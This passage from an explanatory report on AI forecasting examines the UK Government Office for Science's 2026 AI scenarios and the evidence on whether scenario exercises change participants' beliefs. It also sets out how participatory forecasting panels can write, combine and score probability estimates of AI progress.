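The rest of the AI Disappoints scenario may still come true. It predicted that businesses would struggle to use AI, and GO-Science reports that only about one in four UK firms used it in 2026. Someone who dismissed the whole scenario because AI had become more capable could overlook its good prediction about adoption.

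An annex to the 2026 set matches each new scenario with an old one and explains the main changes. This makes the revision much easier to follow, although the annex contains at least one error, giving Slow Burn a score of 2 for access to AI when the scenario itself has a 3. Most of the reasons in the annex concern the design of the set, such as making a scenario fit its theme better. The annex seldom links a change to specific evidence, so readers often can't tell which result led the office to change its view.

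### Is the new slow scenario already too slow?

Some of the evidence in the new scenario set was already out of date when it was published. GO-Science states that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every seven months across many fields. A month earlier, AISI, its partner in the project, had published doubling times of less than five months for cyber and software tasks.

GO-Science's own introduction also implies a faster pace for software. It says that the 50% time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to 12 hours by February 2026, a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings. The doubling time is 4.7 months if measured from GPT-4's release in March 2023, but only about three months if measured from March 2024, the date GO-Science gives for the 4-minute figure. A doubling time of seven months may still be right for some of the other fields, but a reader who applied it to software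 would underestimate the recent pace.

GO-Science's Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios share the slowest trajectory, in which AI completes software tasks by 2030 that would take an experienced person days. When GO-Science released the scenarios, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was already at least two working days.

The timing of the slowdown raises a similar question. If the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 doubled only every seven months, it would reach about 117 hours by January 2028:

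12 × 2^(23/7) ≈ 117 hours, or about three working weeks.

Progress in these scenarios slows only after 2028, so their AI systems should probably be able to do more than the description suggests. But METR's figures are for a 50% chance of success, and an employer would want AI to succeed more often. GO-Science also warns that time horizons don't measure less structured work and that its trajectories are not extrapolations from them. The description may therefore be reasonable if it means what AI can do reliably. GO-Science doesn't state a success rate, which makes this harder to judge.

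The British set could also be too optimistic about progress, because even its lowest capability score stands for AI that is substantially better than in 2026. By contrast, the AI trajectories to 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, vary mainly in the pace of progress and include one in which progress stalls, which officials who use only the British set never have to plan for.

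### How officials use the scenarios

GO-Science recommends three kinds of exercise. In stress testing, officials test a policy against all five scenarios and note where it fails. In backcasting, they choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the third kind, they introduce a shock, such as the discovery that safety checks everyone trusted do not work, and see whether their plans would still work.

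Suppose a labour ministry plans to retrain clerical workers as software testers. In the Slow Burn scenario, AI writes nearly all code but people still check its work, so the plan might succeed for a while. In Transformation Economy, employers have automated much remote work, and the new testers could lose their jobs soon after qualifying. The ministry might shorten the course or prepare people for care work instead.

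These exercises don't require officials to say how capable they think AI will be. GO-Science notes that participants must suspend disbelief to some extent to get value from scenarios. An official can find every weakness in a retraining plan and remain as sceptical about AI as before. GO-Science suggests that teams ask how they would know which future was approaching and what they would have to measure. Those measurements could serve as triggers for reassessment, but GO-Science leaves teams to choose them.

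The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for the health system. It assumed that AI capability would be high and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. Its staff then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about whether the adapted scenarios were credible and complete, and analysed the transcripts by theme.

Leaving out both slow scenarios was efficient, because the department's main concern was how the health system would use and govern advanced AI. But it meant the exercise couldn't show what would happen if the department had overestimated how fast AI would improve. For example, a hospital that cut administrative posts because it expected very capable systems would be short of staff if those systems arrived five years late.

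### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision-makers and deal with the consequences of their earlier choices, whereas a written scenario stays the same whatever they decide. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, teams act for governments and technology companies. Each turn they choose policies and research priorities, and facilitators work out what happens, so the players' choices affect how fast AI advances.

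Facilitators have run 43 games of Intelligence Rising over almost 200 hours, an average of between four and five hours each. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described the lessons of these games in 2024, drawing on the facilitators' experience. For example, players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to make them last. Such observations can help researchers study how people behave in a race to develop AI. But the game assumes that transformative AI is achievable, and facilitators' impressions can't establish whether players came to expect it sooner in real life.

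RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises assume from the start that very advanced AI exists. Participants play senior US officials and discuss how to respond to a crisis involving it, so they don't spend the session arguing about whether such systems will ever exist. Their decisions are weak evidence of their beliefs about AI progress, because someone who thinks AGI is 30 years away can still give sensible advice in an imaginary emergency.

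To learn about players' beliefs, organisers of either exercise would have to ask players for their own forecasts before and after the session. They would also have to specify that the forecasts should be about the real world, because a player who has just spent four hours in a simulated race to build AGI may answer in character.

### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

GO-Science put estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its report. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which people don't even know the range of possible outcomes. It argues that such uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities".

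There are practical reasons not to assign probabilities to scenarios. Officials who hear that one scenario has a 60% chance may stop preparing for the others, and they could keep relying on that number after the evidence no longer supports it. The wide spread of answers in the 2026 survey of national security practitioners suggests that experts would also struggle to agree on a number. And some actions make sense in every scenario. A department that needs better cyber defences in all five scenarios can start improving them without knowing which will happen.

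GO-Science's claim about data is harder to accept. New data can't settle what AI will be like in 2030, but it did rule out some of what the office had considered plausible in 2023, as the rewriting of the AI Disappoints scenario shows. Probabilities can at least roughly describe uncertainty that shrinks as evidence arrives.

Many decisions also require at least a rough probability. Suppose a department could spend £2 million now to avoid a £20 million loss in Take-Off, and the money would be wasted in the other scenarios. On average, the spending is worthwhile only if the chance of Take-Off is above 2/20, or 10%. A stress test can reveal the weakness, but the department also has to estimate that chance to judge whether the repair is worth the cost.

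If GO-Science doesn't provide probabilities, its readers may assign their own without noticing. Someone who treats the five scenarios as equally likely gives slow progress 40%, continued progress 40% and take-off 20%, only because GO-Science wrote two scenarios for each of the first two trajectories and one for the third. The health department went further and set aside the slow scenarios, giving them no weight in its exercise.

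Leaving out probabilities also makes it difficult to hold anyone to account. AI Disappoints did not happen, but because the experts of 2023 gave it no probability, we can't tell whether they thought it unlikely (say 5%), which would count in their favour, or likely (say 60%), which would be a serious mistake. Events that fall outside every scenario can show that the set was too narrow, but scenario writers can avoid this by making the range very wide. GO-Science also expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios, which makes it even harder to say that any of them was wrong.

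The overlap between scenarios makes it hard to assign them probabilities. Outcomes must be mutually exclusive for their probabilities to sum to 100%, and a country could easily pass from Augmented Growth into Transformation Economy. The three capability levels overlap less. GO-Science could define each by a test result in December 2030 and ask its experts to divide 100% among them.

GO-Science would have to wait until the end of 2030 to score experts' forecasts about its 2030 scenarios, which is too late to help anyone prepare. Questions with earlier dates would be more useful. In Augmented Growth, about half of businesses have adopted AI by 2030, while in Slow Burn only a small proportion have integrated it successfully. GO-Science could therefore ask its experts how likely it is that 40% of UK firms will report using AI by the end of 2027. An expert who answered 20% would receive a Brier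 score of 0.04 if firms fell short of that level and 0.64 if they reached it. Officials could still work through the scenarios without seeing any probabilities, and GO-Science could consult its experts' forecasts before writing the next set.

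## Do scenario exercises change what participants believe?

Most of the research comes from outside AI. Psychologists and management researchers have given scenarios to students and transport experts, then recorded how their judgments changed or compared them with the judgments of people who saw no scenarios. A scenario might widen the range of outcomes someone considers without changing their best estimate, or change the estimate without making it more accurate. Either effect might disappear within a week.

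### How a story can loosen an anchor or set a new one

People anchored on an early impression may find it hard to imagine anything very different. Suppose an official formed her view of AI from the chatbots of 2023. If she spends a morning on a scenario in which AI agents handle most of her agency's casework, she can at least picture that future and may stop treating it as impossible. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), the management scholar Paul Schoemaker suggested that scenarios help because people tend to find detailed stories too believable, and this bias can offset their overconfidence about what will happen.

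The same tendency can replace an old anchor with a new one. Each detail added to a scenario makes it less probable, because more things have to happen, but often makes it more convincing. Suppose a scenario for 2030 has four steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.8^4, or about 41%, but a reader who finds every step likely may think the whole scenario is likely too.

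People make this mistake even with short combinations of events. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked for the probability of outcomes that each required three independent events. More than half of the respondents at least once gave the combination a higher probability than its least likely part. The official in the example might therefore leave the session convinced that AI will take over casework in the year the scenario gave.

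### When probabilities add up to more than 100%

Stories can also inflate probabilities when an exercise covers several futures. People give a possibility little weight until someone describes it. *Managing Overconfidence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, recounts a 1988 experiment in which Dubé-Rioux and Russo showed hospitality managers a list of possible causes of a problem. The researchers removed six of the 12 causes in one part of the list. The managers should have moved all the probability of the missing causes to "all other", but they moved very little of it.

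Describing a future in detail makes it seem more likely. Suppose a panel gives a 30% chance that some AI model will reach a 50% time horizon of one working year by the end of 2028, and so a 70% chance that none will. The panel then works through three scenarios in which a model does, each with a different main cause. Members give 15% to larger training runs, 20% to better training methods and 20% to AI systems that speed up AI research. Each number seems modest, but they add up to 55%. With the 70% for "no", the total is 125%.

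The panel might also work through four scenarios in which no model reaches that level. Members give 25% to a shortage of chips, 20% to a loss of funding, 20% to a deliberate slowdown and 25% to current methods ceasing to work, for a total of 90%. The table shows the totals and the result if the panel's secretary scales them back to 100%.

| Futures the panel works through in detail | Yes | No | Total | "Yes" after scaling |
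|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70% | 100% | 30% |
| Only those in which a model gets there | 55% | 70% | 125% | 44% |
| Only those in which no model does | 30% | 90% | 120% | 25% |
| Both kinds | 55% | 90% | 145% | 38% |

With the same evidence, the same panel could report anything from 25% to 44%, depending on which stories it read. Scaling the numbers to add up to 100% does not remove this effect.

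The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that after scenario exercises, the probabilities political experts gave to the possible outcomes summed to more than one. People who assign probabilities to a set of AI scenarios may make the same error. A simple check is to ask participants for the overall probability before they read any scenarios, then compare it with the total afterwards.

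Leaving out some scenarios could have a similar effect even if nobody writes down a number. The UK health department set aside the slow scenarios, which may have led its staff to expect faster progress than they would have after reading all five. This can't be checked without forecasts from before and after the exercise.

### Do scenarios widen the range people consider?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether scenarios make people less sure of their forecasts. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgment, all with students. In Schoemaker's study, MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares, and gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios.

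Three years later, Kuhn and Sniezek got the opposite result. They asked psychology students to forecast social trends over five decades, including world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who read scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who didn't. Phadnis and colleagues point out that only the later study had a control group, and that Schoemaker's students knew more about the subjects they were forecasting. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

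A more recent randomised experiment found no widening. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, asked 68 business students at Bilkent University to forecast the next week's demand for six phones and tablets. All students saw charts of demand over the previous 20 weeks. One group saw only the charts, another also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and a third read strongly worded versions.

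The researchers had generated the charts, so they knew how much demand varied. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 12.5 units for half of the products and 25 for the rest. Students stated how confident they were that demand would fall within 5% of their forecast, and the researchers used these answers to calculate how much variation the students expected. In all three groups, this came to a standard deviation of only 5 or 6 units. Students who had read about a very good and a very bad week still expected much less variation than there was.

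Changing how people are asked for estimates can widen their ranges without telling them a story. Haran, Moore and Morewedge divided the whole range of possible answers into intervals and asked people how likely each one was to contain the true value. In three experiments, this significantly reduced overconfidence in narrow ranges. People who had used the method also considered a broader range of values when they later gave estimates in the usual way.

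A scientific panel could do the same for the longest time horizon that any AI model will reach by the end of 2027, asking members to divide 100% among less than a week, a week to a month, a month to a year, and more than a year. Members would have to consider every possibility, without a well-written story making one of them stand out. None of the studies described here, including the one by Haran and colleagues, tried this with an AI panel.

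### Do scenarios change experts' judgments?

Phadnis and colleagues held one-day workshops at three US transport agencies that had to set priorities for the next 30 years, for instance among highways, rail lines and ports. The agencies invited advisers who knew the region's freight system well, including heads of transport companies and government planners.

A few days before each of the first two workshops, the experts filled in a questionnaire about whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were in that advice. The researchers then assigned each expert to one scenario, at random within each type of organisation. On the morning of the workshop, each group discussed its scenario, voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it, and filled in the questionnaire again. Later, the groups presented their results to each other, and everyone answered the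 questionnaire a third time.

Between the first and last questionnaires, experts at a state transport department changed 55% of 343 judgments, and experts at an ocean port changed 70% of 285. A change could be a different recommendation or just a different level of confidence. Their overall confidence stayed about the same. At the port, it averaged 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after.

The two percentages don't show how much the scenarios changed people's answers, because the workshops had no control group. People often change their answers when asked the same question twice, especially if they were unsure the first time. The port's questionnaire also offered seven levels of confidence and the department's only four, so experts at the port had more ways to change an answer.

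The direction of the changes is better evidence. At the port, 47% of the judgments that changed during the morning became more favourable to the investment, compared with 63% for investments that the group considered useful in its scenario. Unfavourable changes made up 53% of changes overall and 69% for investments that the group considered wasteful. Random inconsistency would not produce this pattern. However, each expert's own vote helped decide whether an investment counted as useful, so part of the pattern may only show that experts answered consistently on the same morning.

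If the pattern is real, scenarios move people towards whatever the scenario favours. A committee might come to support emergency powers over AI companies after a morning on GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, but oppose them after a morning on Slow Burn. Either exercise would have changed its members' views without giving them any new evidence about AI.

Experts were less likely to change judgments they had been completely sure of beforehand. In both workshops, they changed about 36% of these judgments during the morning, compared with 56% of all judgments at the transport department and 71% at the port. This could be a problem for AI governance bodies, because the members who most need to revise an old view may also be the most certain of it. However, the questionnaire may explain part of the difference, since experts who had already chosen the highest level of confidence could not report an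 increase.

In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose how to fund 13 types of infrastructure. The share of choices that committed money to specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. For some purposes a shift towards flexibility is the most useful change, because a labour ministry that keeps its retraining budget flexible is better prepared for several futures. But its officials could keep the budget flexible without changing their minds about which future is likely.

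Other studies have measured how people make decisions instead of what they believe. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) found that people in four companies tended to decide more intuitively after scenario planning. That change doesn't show whether they also changed their expectations about the future.

### Experiments on AI scenarios

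Little of this research concerns AI. A small pilot experiment, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, tested whether a story about an AI crisis changes people's expectations. The researcher recruited 42 people from a Telegram channel connected with LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. About half, chosen at random, first read a story that asked them to imagine being the US president. In the story, advisers say that a Chinese AI system is rapidly improving itself and will soon control China's military, and they recommend an immediate strike. Of these readers, 38% authorised the strike.

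All the participants then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China in the next 100 years.

| Outcome | Without the story | After the story |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
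| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

Random assignment makes this a fairer test than a survey before and after a workshop, and a combined test of the four differences gave a p-value of 0.040. But the groups were small. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, chance alone would typically produce differences of about 8 points between two groups of 21, and the observed differences were between 5 and 9 points. All four differences point the same way, but this adds less support than four independent results would, because someone optimistic about one form of cooperation will probably be optimistic about the others.

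A story about war raised people's estimates of cooperation, so one cannot assume that readers will come to expect whatever a scenario describes. The story may have made them think about why the two countries would want to avoid such a crisis, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger experiments with an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives under a policy future. The system asks about a person's circumstances, writes an opening and suggests how to continue. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, those who used the system this way wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 participants, the stories were about a cyberattack on satellites.

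The researchers randomly assigned some participants to read an expert's story on the same issue instead, and others to use the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. If scores are normally distributed, the average writer felt closer to the risk than about 65% of the readers did.

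The effect on policy views was less consistent. Compared with reading the expert's story, writing increased support for satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations but support for science funding by only 0.16. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect on science funding was not statistically significant. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer views on science funding. Participants who knew less about science funding were also easier to influence.

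These experiments are strong evidence that a short personal story can make a risk feel closer, but much weaker evidence that it changes beliefs, because the researchers did not ask participants how likely a satellite attack was. An official could come to feel that a cyberattack by AI would affect her own family while still thinking its probability is 5%, as she did before. Ashkinaze and colleagues also warn that someone could use such a system to make invented risks feel personal.

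### A talk that moved the median by 20 points

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 shows that a mostly modest change in belief can look large. It was a book talk, not a scenario exercise, but it is a useful comparison because attendees answered the same questions before and after. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

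Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the before-and-after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. But the survey offered only seven ranges of probability, and the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, so a few people moving from one range to the next could shift the median by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of these attendees did not change their answer.

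Attendees who were new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The experts may have found the counterarguments more convincing, or they may already have known everything Soares said. Ten experts are too few to distinguish these explanations from chance.

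The event had no control group, and participants had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. The event still probably caused most of the change, because people rarely change their minds about such a question in an hour for no reason. This does not show that their beliefs became more accurate. Their median before the event was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023, and the event moved them further from that figure, although the researchers may have been wrong.

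### What facilitators and government teams observed

The facilitators of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising have seen far more AI scenario exercises than any of these experimenters. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) believe the game effectively exposed players to the complexity and uncertainty of governing AI. They also report that, among other changes in their own views over nearly four years of games, they became much more worried that a race to build advanced AI could lead to military conflict.

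These impressions may be accurate, but nobody recorded players' forecasts before the games for this study. A player who says at the end that governments are unprepared for AI may have learned this from the game or believed it for years. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players already worked on AI or were training to do so. Even a real change in players' views would be hard to detect from what facilitators remember, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the games.

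The facilitators' accounts of their own views have a similar problem. The games they discuss ran from September 2020 to July 2024, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and much public debate about AI risk. Someone who followed the news but never played might also have become more worried. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened when players acted, and compared notes with each other, as they acknowledge, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In 2024 they said a separate evaluation of the game's effect on participants was forthcoming.

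GO-Science asked members of the public to rank their priorities twice, which allowed a partial before-and-after comparison. The rankings couldn't show whether participants expected AI to advance faster or slower, and the participants were not the officials who would use the scenarios. GO-Science published no forecasts that officials made before and after its workshops. The health department's interviews and RAND's crisis exercises also don't show whether any official revised a belief about AI capability.

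### Do scenarios make forecasts more accurate?

The experiment by Goodwin and colleagues also measured accuracy, and the scenarios made it worse. The best forecast for every product was 125 units, the true average demand. Students who saw only the charts missed it by an average of 16.9 units, those who also read the mild scenarios by 24.3, and those who also read the strong ones by 23.4. A commercial forecasting program, using only the charts, missed it by 10.7.

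The students seem to have used the scenarios to justify overreacting to the latest week. Suppose demand had averaged 125 units but happened by chance to be 150 in the last week. The optimistic scenario would then seem to fit the chart, so students would discount the pessimistic one and raise their forecasts towards 150. They apparently chose whichever scenario matched the most recent week, even though the two opposing scenarios were supposed to keep both possibilities in their minds.

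Officials could easily do this with AI scenarios. After an impressive product release, they might find the fast scenario convincing and forget the slow one, and after a disappointing release they might do the opposite. But this wouldn't necessarily make their forecasts worse. Any reaction to the latest week was a mistake in the experiment because demand had no trend, whereas AI capability does have one, and an unusually high result may be the first sign that it has become steeper. If officials normally react too little to such results, a scenario that makes them react more could improve their forecasts.

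According to Goodwin and colleagues, Schnaars and Topol gave forecasters optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios in a 1987 experiment. The forecasters became more confident in their estimates, but the estimates were neither more nor less accurate. For a governance body this may be worse than no effect, because members who are surer of a wrong estimate will probably be slower to revise it.

Some evidence is more favourable to scenarios, but it concerns decisions, not forecasts. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, an official might approve a safety test that "catches 90% of dangerous models" and reject one that "misses 10%". Scenario planning also had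 a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional planning tools did, though Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated this quality themselves. An official who avoids the framing bias may still rely on an estimate of AI capability that is a year out of date.

The studies of AI beliefs cannot show soon whether those beliefs are accurate. The pilot's questions covered cooperation over the next century, and nobody will be able to usefully score a forecast of human extinction.

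### Do the effects last, and do they speed up revision?

Phadnis and colleagues, Ashkinaze and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all took their final measurements on the day of the exercise or event. Phadnis and colleagues say it is an open question how long the effects of scenarios last, and whether a busy manager's daily work shortens them. An AI panel might hold an exercise in January and agree on its report in June. If members return to their old estimates within a few weeks, the exercise will have little influence on the report unless someone wrote down their conclusions at the time.

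Even a lasting change in belief might have happened just as soon without the exercise. Suppose officials raise their forecast of AI capability after an exercise in March, and colleagues who did not attend make the same change in April after reading about a new model. The exercise brought the change forward by one month. If the colleagues had already changed their forecasts in February, the exercise did not bring it forward at all, although surveys before and after the session would still show a clear effect.

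*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) comes closest to testing whether scenario exercises change what participants believe. It reports a laboratory experiment on people who keep using a strategy after it has stopped working. Participants played a business game with several rounds, in which they had to change their strategy to succeed. Analysing multiple scenarios helped them make the change. According to the abstract, it did so by fostering belief in a new strategy, and its effectiveness depended on how well players had performed before.

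The players' position resembles that of a governance body whose old assumptions about AI served it well for years. The players changed what they did as well as what they said, and the rules of the game made this the right choice. But a game that rewards change cannot show whether scenarios would also lead people to give up a strategy that still works. An AI panel needs to know this too, because in some years it will be right to keep its existing forecast despite an alarming scenario.

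## How does participatory forecasting turn many opinions into a revisable estimate?

In participatory forecasting, each person estimates the probability of an event and revises that estimate later. Unlike most scenario exercises, this produces a dated number that a governance body can compare with later evidence and with its next estimate. But the number can mislead if the question is vague or the forecasters copied each other.

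### Writing a question that events can settle

Suppose a five-member panel met in mid-May 2026 to forecast whether any AI model would reach an 80% time horizon of 8 hours by the end of the year. METR had just estimated this horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about double the previous best, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute had recently asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a similar question.

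Small differences in a question's wording can change what people are forecasting. Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, concerns the same horizon but counts only a Google model on the scale of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the answer depends partly on how much developers can get out of a model of a given size. The site's "community prediction" of July 2029 came from a single forecaster and applied only to that kind of model, so an official would have been wrong to quote it as the crowd's answer to the panel's question.

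The panel also needs a resolution rule, which sets in advance who decides the answer and on what evidence. The panel might accept METR's published central estimate, with attempts to cheat counted as failures. It would also need a fallback in case METR could not publish a usable figure, because METR called its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, about five times its 80% horizon. If that ratio held, a model with an 80% horizon of 8 hours would have a 50% horizon of about 41 hours, far above that limit.

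*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes fallbacks for settling LEAP's question about the best score on FrontierMath, which is normally settled by Epoch AI's published results. If Epoch changes the existing problems, the institute that runs LEAP will commission a test on the original ones. If that is impossible, or if Epoch stops publishing results, the institute will decide the answer with at least three experts from outside the panel. It may also adjust or reject a score if the model was trained on the problems.

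A clear rule can still produce an answer that surprises people. In spring 2026 LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone who wanted to know whether governments would intervene at all needed a broader question, but broadening this one afterwards would have been unfair to people who had forecast under the original rule.

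### Two private estimates, with reasons in between

Each panel member writes down a probability before hearing anyone else's. If the chair spoke first and said 10%, the others might shift their estimates toward that number, and junior members might hesitate to contradict it. Suppose the five private answers are 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%.

Members who forecast privately can still share an anchor, because they often start from the same background figures. LEAP gives its panelists historical data and lets them set a forecast by dragging points on a chart. For a question about the share of US working hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, panelists saw a baseline of 2%. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that a later version of the underlying study gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The survey can't show whether the lower baseline reduced the forecasts.

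Next, the members explain their answers. Four of them might have started from the old record of an hour and a half. Reaching 8 hours from there takes 2.4 doublings, or nearly ten months even if horizons double every four months, so they thought the deadline would probably pass first. The member who said 60% had seen the new figure of 3 hours 6 minutes, which is only 1.4 doublings short of 8 hours. That takes about five and a half months at a four-month doubling time and more than nine months at a seven-month one. With seven and a half months left, the answer depends on which doubling time holds.

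The members then estimate again, still in private, and give 20%, 25%, 30%, 45% and 55%. In this case they moved towards the minority because it had better information, but they could have moved because its spokesman was senior or sounded confident. To be able to tell later which reason applied, the panel should keep both sets of estimates and a sentence from each member on what changed their mind.

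### Combining the answers

A panel can combine its estimates in several ways. For the first round, the median is 20% and the mean is 25%. A third method converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), and takes their geometric mean by multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root:

(0.053 × 0.111 × 0.25 × 0.429 × 1.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.248, or a probability of about 20%.

The methods differ most when one member holds an extreme view.

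| First-round estimates | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| The same, but the highest is 95% | 20% | 32% | 29% |
| The same, but the lowest is 0.1% | 20% | 24% | 10% |

The median stays at 20% however extreme the highest or lowest estimate becomes. This limits the influence of a member with an unfounded extreme view, but also of a lone member who knows something the others don't. The geometric mean of odds gives great weight to near-certainty, so one very overconfident member can halve the result. The panel should choose its method before it sees the estimates, or someone may pick the method that gives the most convenient number.

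LEAP mostly reports medians, which Murphy and colleagues say perform quite well across many settings. It uses means when probabilities must sum to 100%, because medians may not sum to 100%. If three members divide 100% among three scenarios as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for each scenario is 30%, and the medians total 90%.

A single number also hides disagreement. In LEAP's first three surveys, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A panel that publishes its second-round median of 30% should also publish the range from 20% to 55%.

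### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Once the answer is known, the panel can calculate each member's Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Suppose a member believes the probability is p but reports r. The score she should expect is

p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = (r − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is zero only if she reports what she believes. If she believes the probability is 20%, she expects a score of 0.16 for reporting it honestly, 0.20 for saying 0%, and 0.25 for saying 50%. Scoring the unsquared difference would give her a reason to exaggerate, because her expected score would improve from 0.32 for an honest answer to 0.20 for saying 0%.

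The Brier score also gives a reason for averaging. If no model reaches 8 hours in time, the five first-round estimates score 0.10 on average, and their mean scores 0.06. If a model does, the scores are 0.60 and 0.56. Either way, the mean's score is better than the members' average score by the variance of their estimates, although the best member may still score better than the mean.

A forecaster's score on one question is weak evidence of skill. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first has the better expected score, but by only 0.01 per question. They would have to answer more than 300 independent questions before this advantage was about twice the typical error due to chance. A small panel that answers ten questions a year can use scores to notice gross mistakes, but not to rank its members.

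Prizes can also undo the incentive to forecast honestly. If only the top forecaster wins, a bold forecast with a small chance of coming first may pay better than a careful one. Murphy and colleagues mention this danger for large prizes.

### Asking again

To revise its estimate, the panel has to ask the question again. If the deadline stays at the end of 2026, members should lower their probabilities as the months pass without a new record, because less time remains. If the panel instead asks each time about the next eight months, an unchanged probability may be reasonable. A fixed deadline makes revisions easier to compare and score, but a moving one is more useful to a ministry that always plans eight months ahead. The panel can ask both questions, as long as it doesn't compare their answers with each other.

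### Five ways to organise a forecast

The five main forms of participatory forecasting use these steps differently. RAND researchers developed the oldest, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. The later IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is close to the procedure in the example.

| Form | How it works | Anchoring | Deference to rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Members answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of answers and reasons after each | The summary can become an anchor | Low, because members don't know who gave which answer |
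| IDEA protocol | Members estimate privately, discuss the results, and estimate privately again | The first estimate is independent, but the discussion can introduce an anchor | Possible in the discussion, though the second estimate is private |
| Tournament | Many forecasters compete for accuracy and revise when they like | Strongest if they see the crowd's forecast before answering | Low, because scores matter more than job titles |
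| Standing panel | The same people answer new and repeated questions for years | Members may stay close to their earlier answers | Low if they answer separately |
| Prediction market | Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens | The current price is an anchor, but traders can profit by correcting it | Low, but traders with more money can move the price further |

The IDEA protocol seems the best fit for a small governance body. It includes a discussion, so a specialist can tell the others about a new result, but members don't have to agree on a number. Delphi offers more protection from a domineering chair, but members who see that most of the group said 20% may move towards that figure without learning anything. Convergence over the rounds is therefore not evidence of accuracy.

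Tournaments and markets need many participants, and their questions must resolve soon. Competition can also discourage people from sharing what they know. A contract that pays £1 if an event happens and trades at 20p implies a probability of roughly 20%, but that price may reflect only a few trades. A regulator would also have a problem if its staff could bet on events that their own decisions affect.

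### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

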